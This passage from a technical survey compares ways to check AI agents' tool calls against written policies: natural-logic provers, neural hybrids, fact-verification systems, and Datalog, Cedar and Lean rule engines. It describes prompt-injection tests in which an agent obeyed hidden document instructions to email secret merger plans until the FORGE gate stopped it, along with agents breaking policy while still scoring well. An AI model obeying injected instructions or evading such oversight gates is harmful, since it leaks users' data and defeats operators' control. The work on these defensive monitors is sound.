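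$$\text{precision} \;=\; \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 actions break the rule and that LangPro does as well on them as on SICK. The gate would block about seven of the ten violations and two or three of the 990 harmless actions. Its precision would be about 74%, although 98.6% of LangPro's contradiction verdicts on SICK were right. If only one action in 1,000 breaks the rule, precision falls to 22%. These figures are rough because they are based on seven errors. The actual false alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 0.5%, which would put precision between about 58% and 87% at ten violations per 1,000 actions.

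The gate would interrupt a person more often if it also sent them entailment verdicts as probable errors. LangPro wrongly reported an entailment for 25 neutral pairs, or 0.9%. At that rate, about nine more of the harmless actions would go to a person, and only 38% of all interruptions would involve a real violation. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for prohibitions, because a description of one action rarely seems to entail a sentence beginning with "no".

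A larger problem is that the calculation assumes a single rule, while the airline policy has 57. If each comparison had an independent 0.25% chance of a false alarm, a harmless action would have a 13% chance of setting off at least one, and the gate would block about 130 harmless actions for every seven violations it caught. The real number of false alarms should be much lower, because most rules are unrelated to a given action, whereas the two sentences in a SICK pair usually share a long phrase and are easy to confuse. Even so, false alarms increase with the number of rules, so an operator should compare each tool call only with the rules that could apply to it.

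Some of LangPro's false alarms may be errors in the labels. For example, it found a contradiction between "The person is not going into the water" and "The man is going into the water", which is correct if the person is the man. Its misses are harder to attribute to the labels. LangPro returned "neutral" for "Nobody is cooking okra in a pan" and "Someone is cooking okra in a pan", which have the same form as a rule and a violation. The parser had misparsed the second sentence to imply that someone was an okra. LangPro's background knowledge included the fact that no person is an okra, so it treated the sentence as impossible and drew no conclusion.

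Most of the differences between image captions and policies would make a gate's task harder. SICK's sentences are short and describe visible scenes in common words. Abzianidze also used half the dataset to improve LangPro by hand, adding rules for phrases such as "a group of" whenever they caused failures. An operator would have to do similar work for the vocabulary of its own policy, or the gate would probably miss more than three violations in ten.

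### Current language models

Neural models overtook the provers in accuracy years ago. *MonaLog* reports that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored 86.7% on SICK's original labels, about nine points more than MonaLog. On the corrected labels, BERT scored 85.0% and MonaLog 81.7%. Both of BERT's scores are higher than the rate at which people agree with the original labels, so SICK is of little use for measuring newer models.

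There is less evidence about how current models handle the patterns that natural logic was designed for. Searches in December 2026 found no MED scores or separate negation tests for models released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest substitute is tests on syllogisms. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, each of the form "all … are", "no … are", "some … are" or "some … are not", so it tests quantifiers together with simple negation.

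Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, gave language models 9,600 syllogisms in English and Chinese to test whether the models assume that the things a premise mentions exist. Traditional logic lets a reader infer from "All unicorns are hairy animals" that some hairy animals are unicorns. Modern logic doesn't, since there may be no unicorns. Of the 24 forms in the test, 15 are valid in both systems and nine only in the traditional one. The table shows how often four models' answers to the English problems agreed with modern logic.

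| Model | The conclusion's subject exists | The conclusion's subject does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.0% | 64.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92.5% | 78.4% |

A model that accepted every argument would score 62.5%, so Gemini 3 Pro Preview must have accepted almost all the arguments about things that don't exist. This is more a switch to the traditional convention than a failure of reasoning, but the switch could matter in a gate. Suppose the rule is that all refunds over $500 go to a manager, and there were no such refunds today. Under the traditional convention, the record doesn't satisfy the rule, because no such refund went to a manager. A prover always applies the convention its developers built in.

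GPT-5's perfect score is impressive, but the test is narrow. Every argument in it is valid in traditional logic, so it doesn't test whether models can reject arguments that are invalid on both views. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and stronger models have replaced it.

Small models do worse. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, tested several models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on logic problems in English and in various formal notations. The best F1 score was about 0.69 after extra training, and no model scored above 0.47 without it. The study opens by stating that language models "struggle with logical tasks", but its results don't apply to the largest models.

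Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, measured how much a prover helps a small model. They entered a public competition in which systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of whether their conclusions were believable. Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was right on 84.2% of their validation problems when it judged the arguments directly. When it only translated them into first-order logic and a theorem prover did the reasoning, accuracy rose to 95.8%. When the model reasoned over its own formulas instead, accuracy was 79.2%, so the gain came from the prover, not the translation.

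The prover also made the system's judgments of validity depend less on whether an argument was believable. Kartáč and colleagues measured this bias as the average difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments and between plausible and implausible ones. It was 14.7 points for the model alone and 2.3 points with the prover. A learned judge with this bias might allow an action that seems sensible but breaks an odd rule. The competition ranked entries by accuracy with a penalty for this bias, and the system came 19th of 35. Its accuracy was 95.3%, while some other entries were nearly perfect. Only four entries showed more bias than chance could explain.

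The theorem prover in that experiment used first-order logic, but a natural logic prover would be just as unaffected by whether a conclusion is believable. Neither kind has been shown to be more accurate than the strongest language models. LangPro's low rate of false contradictions might still be an advantage, but nobody appears to have published a comparable count for a current model. The clearest gain is for small models, which an operator might choose for a gate because the gate has to run before every tool call.

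## Combining natural logic with neural models

When LangPro reported a contradiction on SICK, it was almost always right, but it missed about three in ten of the contradictions in the dataset. Neural models find more contradictions but give no proof. Several research groups have therefore built hybrids, in which a network does part of the prover's work. How far an operator can rely on the resulting proof depends on which part the network does.

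### The prover answers first

The simplest hybrid leaves the prover unchanged. *MonaLog* describes one that keeps the prover's answer when it is "entailment" or "contradiction" and uses BERT's answer when the prover's is "neutral". On SICK's corrected labels, this hybrid scored just under 86%, one point more than BERT alone. MonaLog's developers hadn't tuned the prover to the original labels, and on those the hybrid scored 85.4%, slightly less than BERT alone.

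A gate built this way would have a full derivation for every conflict the prover finds, but only a verdict for the others. On the corrected labels, MonaLog found 73.6% of the contradictions by itself. It would probably find a smaller share of policy violations.

The fallback doesn't reduce false alarms, because the gate would block an action whenever either component found a conflict. It would therefore produce the prover's false alarms as well as nearly all of the network's. An operator could reduce the number of wrongly blocked actions by blocking automatically only when the prover proves a conflict, and asking a person about conflicts that only the network finds.

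### Recognising paraphrases during the search

Provers often fail because two sentences say the same thing in different words. LangPro and MonaLog rely on hand-written rules for this, and no list of rules covers every rewording. Chen, Gao and Moss (2021), in *NeuralLog*, describe a prover that uses a network for it:

1. Chen and Gao's marker, Udep2Mono, assigns polarities to the first sentence.
2. A controller pairs up the words of the two sentences by similarity and uses the differences to decide which kind of edit to try.
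3. The prover replaces words, using WordNet and a similar database, and inserts or deletes modifiers wherever the polarities allow it.
4. Where the difference is more complicated, ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, estimates the probability that two phrases are paraphrases. If this exceeds 0.85, the prover may swap them.
5. Another network measures how close each new sentence is to the target. The prover keeps the closest ones and repeats the process.

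If the search reaches the second sentence, the verdict is "entailment". Otherwise the controller looks for signs of contradiction, such as a change from "no" to "some", and checks that no other difference cancels them.

The network in step 5 only guides the search, so its errors can make the prover miss a derivation but can't make it accept an invalid one. The prover relies on the paraphrase network in step 4 to justify some steps of the derivation. The soundness theorems don't cover those steps, so that network's errors can make the prover accept an invalid derivation.

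In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the program matched "are holding fishing poles" with "are holding tools used for fishing", which is broader because it also covers nets. The swap is valid in the original sentence, about two men by the water, because the phrase is in a positive position. But the same swap would turn "Nobody is holding fishing poles" into "Nobody is holding tools used for fishing", which doesn't follow. The same error could affect prohibitions. If the network accepted "customer documents" as a paraphrase of "customer records", the company's rule would also cover price lists and brochures.

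NeuralLog scored 90.3% on SICK, against 86.7% for BERT and 84.4% for the best purely logical system in the comparison. Both halves of the program were necessary:

| Version of NeuralLog | Accuracy on SICK | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| full system | 90.3% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| without the paraphrase network | 71.4% | 68.9% | 79.3% |
| without the monotonicity steps | 74.7% | 74.5% | 75.1% |

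The full system's precision is well below the 98.0% that Chen and colleagues list for LangPro. The two figures may be averaged differently, but one would expect precision to drop when a network approves some of the steps.

On MED, which tests monotonicity directly, NeuralLog scored 93.4%, compared with 71.6% for a version of BERT with extra training on monotonicity. NeuralLog did slightly better on phrases in negative positions (93.9%) than in positive ones (91.4%). This is the best evidence that a natural logic hybrid can handle the inferences a prohibition needs. However, the MED pairs mostly rely on relations between ordinary words, while a policy depends on the company's own terms.

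### Predicting the relations

A network can also supply the lexical relations, leaving projection and joining to the logic. MacCartney and Manning's NatLog already predicted these relations with a trained model, but it needed training examples labelled with the relation between two words. In *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (2020), Feng, Zheng and colleagues trained a model using only sentence-level labels.

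For each word in the second sentence, their network assigns a probability to each of the seven relations. The model then applies the projection table to these probabilities. If *ρ* is the projection that the surrounding words cause, the probability of a relation *k′* after projection is the sum of the probabilities of all the relations that turn into it:

$$\bar p_{k'} \;=\; \sum_{k\,:\,\rho(k)=k'} p_k$$

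Suppose a network gives "customer records" and "the March invoices" a 70% chance of ⊐, a 20% chance of ∣ and a 10% chance of #. Projection through a sentence beginning with "some agent" leaves ⊐ unchanged but turns ∣ into #, so the chances become 70% for ⊐ and 30% for #. To join relations, the model multiplies their probabilities and adds up the products that lead to the same result. Another network component adjusts the weights.

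Every operation in this chain is differentiable, so a small change in the network's parameters changes the final verdict smoothly. Training can therefore trace an error in the verdict back to the relations and adjust them, even though they are unlabelled.

The built-in logic helped the model generalize to cases it hadn't been trained on. Feng and colleagues trained several models only on pairs where the changed phrase was in a positive position, then tested them on pairs where it was in a negative one. BERT got 13.7% of the test pairs right, so it had apparently learned that a sentence always implies the same sentence with a broader phrase. The natural logic model got 63.1% right when it joined relations from left to right and 70.8% when it followed the parse tree.

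A network trained on verdicts can reach the right verdict through wrong relations. For example, it can give the first pair of words a relation that determines the verdict and label every other pair "equivalence". To measure this, Feng and colleagues built a test set with the correct relation at every step of each derivation. Their best model had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.49 on these relations, so roughly half of the relations it would present as a proof were wrong.

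*Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* describes a later system from the same group that addresses this problem during training. The network proposes a relation for each phrase, and the training program runs the resulting derivation. The program then looks up the phrases in WordNet and may change up to three of the proposed relations to ones that WordNet supports, favouring changes that lead to the correct verdict. If the derivation still fails, the program looks for any single change that repairs it. The network learns from both the original and the revised derivation, and after training it runs without these lookups and revisions.

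The revision barely changed accuracy on SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs about photographs, where the system scored 87.5% with it and 87.6% without it. But it raised accuracy on MED from 60.7% to 66.7%. Three graduate students also found 80 of 100 explanations plausible with the revision and 68 without it. An operator who checked only the accuracy of a hybrid's verdicts could therefore miss a large difference in the quality of its proofs.

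Replacing the underlying network had an even larger effect. The system normally uses GPT-2, which reads from left to right and so can't use later phrases when it assigns a relation. With BERT, which reads the whole sentence at once, only 29 of the 100 explanations were plausible. In 82% of the cases the students reviewed, the BERT version tended to decide the verdict at the first phrase and then choose relations that preserved it. The derivation then follows the join table but has little to do with why the phrases conflict.

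The system scored 95.1% on new combinations of quantifiers and replacements after training on 3,270 examples, compared with 69.2% for BERT. But its score fell to about 61% when the test sentences began with an irrelevant phrase, such as "Near the shore". An ordinary prover can ignore a phrase that both sentences share. Both neural systems merge negation with alternation, because their training data does little to distinguish the two. As a result, they can't handle double negation, because two alternations don't cancel the way two negations do.

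### Checking claims against evidence

Fact-checking programs have taken this approach furthest. They compare a claim with passages of evidence and report whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or doesn't settle it. A gate could treat the action description as the claim and the rule as the evidence, so that "refuted" would mean a violation.

The main dataset is FEVER, which contains claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) trained a language model to write a proof for each claim as a list of triples, each containing a phrase from the claim, a phrase from the evidence and the relation between them. If a claim calls a novel a short story, one triple pairs "short story" with "novel" and marks them as alternation. An automaton like NaturalLI's then turns the sequence of relations into a verdict.

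The program restricts what the model can write. Claim phrases must follow the claim word for word, evidence phrases must come from the evidence, and relations must come from a fixed list. The automaton uses only the proof to reach a verdict, so the proof is also faithful, meaning that it reflects how the program reached its verdict. But neither the restrictions nor faithfulness ensures that the relations are correct.

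FEVER contains no proofs to learn from, so Krishna and colleagues generated about 145,000 proofs by aligning phrases and looking up their relations in WordNet and other databases. They discarded sequences of relations that led to the wrong verdict. To choose among the rest, they used records of how annotators had altered each claim. ProoFVer's accuracy on FEVER's development set was about 80%, but only 58.3% when they trained it without those records. Its best version scored 79.5% on the test set, which was then the highest accuracy on FEVER's public ranking.

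Some of ProoFVer's mistakes would matter when checking actions against rules. One claim was that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", but in the evidence it is a comedy drama. ProoFVer marked "neither a drama" as one negation, which moved the automaton to "refuted", and "nor comedy" as another, which moved it back to "supported". A rule that agents may neither email nor upload customer records could cause the same error if an agent did both. ProoFVer also accepted a claim that a song "is mistakenly attributed" to the musician who made it, and it assigned the same relations with or without the word "mistakenly".

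#### Asking questions instead of training on proofs

Few operators could produce 145,000 proofs about their own policy. *QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) reduced the requirement to 32 annotated claims by using a model's answers to yes-or-no questions to determine the relations. For the Acme email, the questions might include "Does 'the March invoices' entail 'customer records'?" and "Does 'the March invoices' exclude 'customer records'?" If several answers are yes, the program takes the most probable relation. If all are no, it records #.

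The program also tries different ways of dividing the claim. "Was incapable of writing" plainly conflicts with "She also wrote four books", but the conflict is hard to see when the phrase is split into "was incapable" and "of writing". Trying several divisions raised accuracy by 7.7 points.

Trained on 32 annotated claims, QA-NatVer scored 64.0% on FEVER, or 70.3% with a stronger language model. ProoFVer scored 36.2% with the same claims and 78.5% with its full training set. But people who checked 114 relations from the two systems' proofs judged 87.8% of QA-NatVer's correct and 63.4% of ProoFVer's. ProoFVer sometimes failed to mark even identical phrases as equivalent. Aly and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts to the right verdict from its automatically generated training proofs.

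Even 87.8% accuracy per relation is low for a system that decides whether an AI's action may proceed. If errors were independent, a proof with four relations would contain no errors only 59% of the time. The relations in FEVER are also easier than those in a policy. In the 68 proofs that Aly and colleagues annotated, 183 of the 354 relations were equivalences. Only 16 paired a broader evidence phrase with a narrower claim phrase, which is how a general rule relates to most phrases in a particular action.

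QA-NatVer's proofs are less independent of the network than they appear. The program chooses among the possible proofs of a claim by adding two scores: the average probability of the proof's relations, and the probability that the network assigns to the proof's verdict based on the claim and evidence as a whole. A proof can therefore be chosen partly because it supports the verdict the network would have given anyway. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points without the second score, but a gate that needs an independent check on a network's judgment should still omit that score.

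The questions also cover only the two phrases, and the program has no separate projection step. If it compared "written approval" with "any approval" and left out the "without" before both, it would record a widening even though the whole sentence narrows, and would miss a violation of the company's softened rule. Including "without" in both phrases avoids this error.

#### Removing the training data

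*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) presents Zero-NatVer, a program that needs no annotated proofs. It uses Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to divide the claim into phrases, find the matching evidence and write a short explanation of each match. The program searches the explanation for signs of support or refutation and considers only the relations that fit. It then asks the model ten differently worded questions about each of these relations and averages the answers, and an automaton computes the verdict.

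Strong and colleagues tested the program on four English datasets. Three contain real-world claims about climate (Climate-FEVER), science (SciFact) and health (PubHealth). The fourth, HoVer, has artificial claims that need several pieces of evidence. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| System | Training on proofs | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth | HoVer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
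| ProoFVer | 145,000 FEVER claims | 43.4 | 49.2 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 52.9 |
| QA-NatVer with Flan-T5 | 64 FEVER claims | 47.4 | 56.7 | 61.8 | 63.5 | 57.3 |
| QA-NatVer with Llama 3 8B | none | 36.5 | 43.7 | 68.8 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| Zero-NatVer with Llama 3 8B | none | 51.1 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, asked directly | none | 58.6 | 57.0 | 78.2 | 57.0 | 62.7 |

Zero-NatVer was on average 8.96 points more accurate than QA-NatVer, the next-best natural logic system without training on proofs, when both used the same language model. It also beat both trained systems on all the real-world claims. ProoFVer's accuracy fell from almost 80% on FEVER to less than 50% on climate and science, so training on one kind of text prepared it poorly for another. Accuracy should drop similarly when an operator moves a trained system from Wikipedia to company policy.

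However, asking Llama 3 8B directly for a verdict was more accurate on average than building a proof with it, though proofs were more accurate on SciFact and HoVer. Strong and colleagues point out that the model may have seen some of the test datasets in training, which would raise the accuracy of direct answers more than that of proofs. These results all come from a small 2024 model, so they don't show whether building a proof would still reduce accuracy with today's much stronger models.

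Part of Zero-NatVer's reasoning also takes place outside the proof. One claim is that *Oliver Twist* came out before *The Pickwick Papers*, while the evidence dates them to 1837 and 1836. The neural model matched "was published before" with the two dates and added a hint that they refute it. No rule of natural logic compares dates, so the model did the comparison and the proof records only the result. Without these hints, Zero-NatVer's accuracy fell by 6.8 points on average.

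### Doing without the automaton

*MorphNLI* (Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) is more recent and follows natural logic even more loosely. It uses a language model to write the edits that turn one sentence into the other, and a second network labels each edit as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The program then takes the first label that isn't "entailment" as its verdict, instead of using the automaton. Negru and colleagues also tried the automaton, but found that the simple rule worked better with these labels.

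The method helps most on unfamiliar text. A classifier trained on SICK scored 46.9% on MNLI, a dataset drawn from ten kinds of writing. Its score rose to 52.8% when it judged the edits one at a time. The method made the classifiers less accurate on text like their training data.

Under the simple rule, the verdict on a prohibition depends on the order of the edits. If the first edit changes "No agent" to "The agent", its label is "contradiction" and the remaining edits no longer matter, so the program would find a violation even if the agent was only booking a meeting room. If that edit comes last, the verdicts are right. The Acme email gives a series of entailments followed by a contradiction, while the meeting room gives "neutral" at an earlier edit. NaturalLI's automaton can also handle cases where the "No agent" edit comes first, because a later widening moves it from "contradiction"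 to "unknown".

Other recent work also uses a strict checker, but with formal logic instead of natural logic. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) pair language models with theorem provers in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) trains models to write proofs that a solver can check step by step.

### One wrong relation

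Suppose an operator builds a gate modeled on QA-NatVer, and an agent tries to email a product brochure to Acme. The company's rule doesn't forbid this. But the network classifies the brochure as a kind of customer record, perhaps because brochures go to customers.

| Phrase in the rule | Phrase in the action | Relation from the network | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | The agent | ∣ | contradiction |
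| sends | emails | ⊐ | contradiction |
| customer records | the product brochure | ⊐ (wrong) | contradiction |
| to an outside company | to Acme | ⊐ | contradiction |

The gate blocks the email and prints this table as its reason. The relation in the third line is wrong, but the other three are right and the automaton makes no mistake. The proof looks just like the correct one for the March invoices. With the right relation in the third line, the state would be "unknown", because sending a brochure is compatible with sending no customer records.

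A wrong relation can also hide a violation. If the network classified invoices and customer records as separate kinds of document, the proof for the March invoices would end in "unknown", and a default-allow gate would let them through. If it labeled Acme the exact opposite of an outside company, the automaton would move from "contradiction" back to "entailment", as it did with "neither a drama nor comedy". A gate that treats entailment by a prohibition as a probable error would at least send that case to a person.

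In return, a person can find the mistake in the third line without knowing anything about the network. They can correct the relation, run the automaton again and release the email. The gate can also store the correction, so it never has to query the network about brochures again. Editing a learned judge's written explanation would achieve none of this, because the judge's verdict doesn't depend on that text in the same way.

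Some evidence suggests that people can read these proofs. Volunteers who didn't know natural logic predicted ProoFVer's verdicts correctly 81.7% of the time from proofs with the relations put into plain English, and 69.4% of the time from the evidence alone. In a similar test of QA-NatVer's proofs, people predicted the verdicts correctly 90% of the time. Three people also checked individual relations for Aly and colleagues, and all three agreed on 84.8% of them.

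Predicting a verdict is easier than noticing that it is wrong, though, and neither study tested whether readers of a complete proof would spot a bad relation. Reading proofs also works better for finding wrongly blocked actions than missed violations, because nobody is likely to read the proofs for thousands of allowed actions. This problem would be avoided if a person approved each new relation in advance, as with the facts that LangPro learns.

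### Using natural logic to train and test a network

Natural logic can also generate training examples for a neural network, which then makes the decisions. When a prover derives one sentence from another, the two form a labelled pair with almost no extra work. *MonaLog* used such pairs to enlarge the SICK training set from about 1,200 entailments and 700 contradictions to about 30,000 and 14,000. Its developers checked 100 of the generated pairs and found every label correct, though ten pairs were unnatural, such as one in which a man chopped mushrooms "with a knife with a knife".

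Training on the larger set raised BERT's accuracy on the corrected labels from 85.0% to 86.5%. The prover generates no neutral pairs, so the extra data could bias a network against answering "neutral". To counter this, MonaLog's developers changed BERT's answer to "neutral" whenever its confidence in another verdict was below 95%. Accuracy reached 87.5% with this change and with the prover answering first.

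Generated data can help much more where ordinary data has a gap. Most sentence pairs in the large training sets change a phrase in a positive position. Chen and colleagues cite results in which BERT, trained on such data, was right on only 22.8% of MED's pairs with a phrase in a negative position. Adding HELP, a set of about 36,000 pairs generated from polarity marks, raised this to 70.3%. But accuracy on positive positions fell from 82.7% to 76.0%, so the extra training partly replaced one bias with another. An operator could train a small judge on similar pairs generated from its own rules, with a balance of positive and negative positions.

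The same technique can produce tests. Feng and colleagues made theirs by adding a second edit to MED pairs and using the join table to calculate the correct result. They checked a sample by hand, and more than 96% of the examples were correct.

An operator could test a learned judge in this way without labelling a single action. Let *J*(*r*, *a*) be the judge's verdict on rule *r* and action description *a*. Since a conflict survives any narrowing of the action, a consistent judge should satisfy, for any *b* ≤ *a*,

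$$J(r,a)=\text{BLOCK} \;\Rightarrow\; J(r,b)=\text{BLOCK}$$

A judge that blocks "The agent emails invoices to Acme" should also block "The agent emails the March invoices to Acme at noon". If it allows the second action, at least one of its answers is wrong. A program could generate thousands of such pairs from each rule and retest the judge on them whenever the operator changes its model or instructions.

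A judge that blocks everything passes all of these tests, so the set should also include actions that a rule plainly doesn't cover. The tests are also valid only if the judge blocked the first action because of a real conflict, not for lack of information. Under the company's softened rule, a cautious judge might block an email because the description doesn't mention approval, and then correctly allow the same email "with written approval". The second description is more specific, but the change of verdict isn't inconsistent.

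## The alternatives: translating rules into code, or asking a model to judge

Existing systems gate agents' actions without natural logic. Some ask a trained model to judge whether an action is allowed. Others translate the policy into a formal language. Usually a language model writes the translation as code, and a rule engine runs that code before each action.

### Policies in Datalog

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a gate that enforces policies written in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database querying. A Datalog rule has its conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. The company's rule might become:

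```
Deny(a) :- Sends(a), Attaches(a, d), CustomerRecord(d),
           Recipient(a, c), OutsideCompany(c).
Sends(a) :- Emails(a).
CustomerRecord(d) :- Invoice(d).
```

The first rule blocks an action *a* if it sends a document *d* that is a customer record to a recipient *c* that is an outside company. The other two rules state that emailing is sending and that invoices are customer records. Given database entries for Acme and the attached file, the program derives that it must block the email to Acme. It needs the same facts as the natural logic derivation, and for a rule this simple the two methods perform almost the same inferences.

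Datalog and natural logic differ more on the softened rule, which allows sending with written approval. Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false. If the records contain no approval, the extra condition `not WrittenApproval(a)` holds and the gate blocks the email. A natural logic prover finds no conflict unless the action description states that approval is missing.

Datalog rules can also refer to themselves, which lets them follow a chain of influence. FORGE keeps a graph of the messages, tool calls and results that may have influenced each later event. One rule marks an event as tainted if it depends on another tainted event, so the mark spreads from a malicious document to everything that depends on it. Palumbo and colleagues tested this with a document containing hidden instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. An agent running GPT-4.1-mini obeyed the instructions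 in all five trials when only its prompt forbade sending the email, and FORGE stopped it in all five. FORGE still let harmless emails through. A natural logic gate would need trusted code to keep the same graph and add the result to the action description.

An off-the-shelf language model can translate a plain-language policy into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues state that this step has no formal guarantee, so they also check that each requirement in the text has at least one formal rule (coverage) and that the text justifies each formal rule (faithfulness). Further analysis can find contradictions and redundant rules. If a check fails, somebody has to revise the Datalog before the gate enforces it.

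They translated the airline and retail policies from τ²-Bench into several dozen rules each, and ran three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) four times on every task. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The rows for blocked actions cover only the combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked an action at least once.

| Tasks | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
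|---|---|---|
| Airline, all | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline, with a blocked action | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Retail, all | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Retail, with a blocked action | 74.0% | 82.3% |

Blocking an action seems to have helped more often than it hurt. FORGE returns its reason for blocking a call, so the agent can correct its mistake and try again. The typical decision took less than a millisecond.

Stricter policies can make agents fail more legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, one FORGE policy cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

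None of these figures measures how well the Datalog matches the English. Success on τ²-Bench is weak evidence of compliance, because the benchmark mostly scores outcomes. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those trials still received full marks.

### Agent instructions in Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates an agent's system prompt, tool definitions and any policy documents into Cedar. Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what.

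1. A program turns the tool definitions into a schema, which lists the actions and data that a rule may mention.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, writes candidate rules.
3. A "hard critic" built from Cedar's own tools looks for syntax errors, terms outside the schema, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect.
4. A "soft critic", which is another language model, compares the rules with the original text.
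5. The generator revises the rules in response to both critics.

The pipeline has no step in which a person approves the rules, although Mondl and colleagues chose Cedar partly because engineers can read it. The hard critic can't detect a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. If the model wrote "inside company" where the policy has "outside company", and the schema contained both terms, the rule could pass all the hard critic's checks. Only the soft critic, which is a learned judge, would be likely to catch the error.

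Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. Another group had written an 88-rule safety policy for the benchmark and programmed 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from the same policy, added some that a model had copied from the other group's software, and replayed recorded runs through them. Of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record, Cedar blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary ones and all 99 whose prompts were meant to manipulate the agent.

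Mondl and colleagues attribute the high block rate to the pipeline's wider coverage of the policy. Some of the blocks were probably right, since the hand-written rules had already found violations in up to 39% of the ordinary runs. But a gate that blocked every change to a record would have had an even higher block rate. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before it changes anything. A live agent might have done so after the first block, but these runs were recorded, so the agent couldn't respond. The experiment shows that the pipeline produces rules that a gate can enforce, but not that those rules block the right actions.

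### Verifiers with proofs in Lean

Bhat and colleagues offer a stronger check in one version of their system, interwhen. Its input is the policy, a description of the task and a list of the agent's tools. A frontier language model writes three things for each rule in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs:

- a specification *S*, which states the rule formally
- a verifier *v*, which is a program that tests the rule
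- a proof that the two always agree

$$\forall x\;\big(v(x) = \text{true} \;\Leftrightarrow\; S(x)\big)$$

One retail rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. The specification defines a valid destination, the verifier tests whether a given destination is valid, and the proof covers every possible input. If the proof fails, the model tries again. Once the proof succeeds, a person only has to compare the short specification with the English sentence. Bhat and colleagues made this comparison for all 20 rules in the benchmark's telecom policy and found no mismatches. Generating the telecom verifiers cost about $2.

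Before each action, a parser reads the tool's name and arguments, and a small language model extracts other values from the user's message. Neither made an error in a check of 14,587 tool calls and 398 extracted values. The table shows how different sets of verifiers changed the success rate of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, on the 114 telecom tasks.

| Verifiers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
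| Rules from the policy | 42.1% |
| The same, plus rules inferred from practice runs | 71.1% |
| The same, plus a check that the agent has done everything requested | 87.7% |
| The full set, with the policy verifiers in Lean | 83.8% |

The policy by itself accounts for only about ten points of the gain, partly because the written policy was incomplete. For example, it let agents add at most 2 GB of mobile data to a customer's plan, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. Even a perfect translation or natural logic proof would have allowed 1 GB.

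On AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid unsafe actions, verifiers based on the policy raised the safety score from 48.8% to 58.3%, but the helpfulness score on tasks that the agent could complete safely fell from 98.2% to 95.4%. Bhat and colleagues attribute this drop to vague parts of the policy, where their verifiers err on the side of caution.

### Computing what an agent still has to do

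To enforce some duties, a gate has to compute which actions the agent still has to take. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) does this for a simulated in-car voice assistant. A language model compiles the car's operating policy into rules once, and a program can execute some of them. For example, when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, one rule requires it to close every window that is more than 20% open. The executable version specifies the tool that reads the window positions, the condition to test and the call that closes a window.

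Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are 0% and 10% open. The assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning. The program predicts the state of the car after that action, lists the remedies that the rule requires and removes the ones that the assistant has already carried out or proposed:

$$\text{owed} \;=\; \text{required} \setminus (\text{done} \cup \text{proposed})$$

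The program then sends the assistant two ready-to-use calls, one for each front window. If the assistant had also proposed opening all the windows halfway, the program would have required it to close all four. A natural logic prover given only "The assistant turns on the air conditioning" would return "neutral", because the sentence doesn't mention windows.

If the calls in a rule's executable version don't match the car's tools, the compiler discards that version and keeps the rule only as advice. This check catches malformed calls but not mistranslated rules.

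Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant. At least one attempt succeeded on 80.0% of the tasks, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' baseline. All three succeeded on 53.3%, compared with 50.0% for the baseline, a difference of one task. The system also ran 25 other automatic checks, so the results don't isolate the effect of the compiled duties. Each turn took 19.2 seconds, a long wait for a driver, compared with 3.2 seconds for the baseline. The system did worst on ambiguous requests. Code can confirm that the assistant asked a question and received a "yes", but it can't determine whether the assistant needed to ask.

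### Whether the code matches the English

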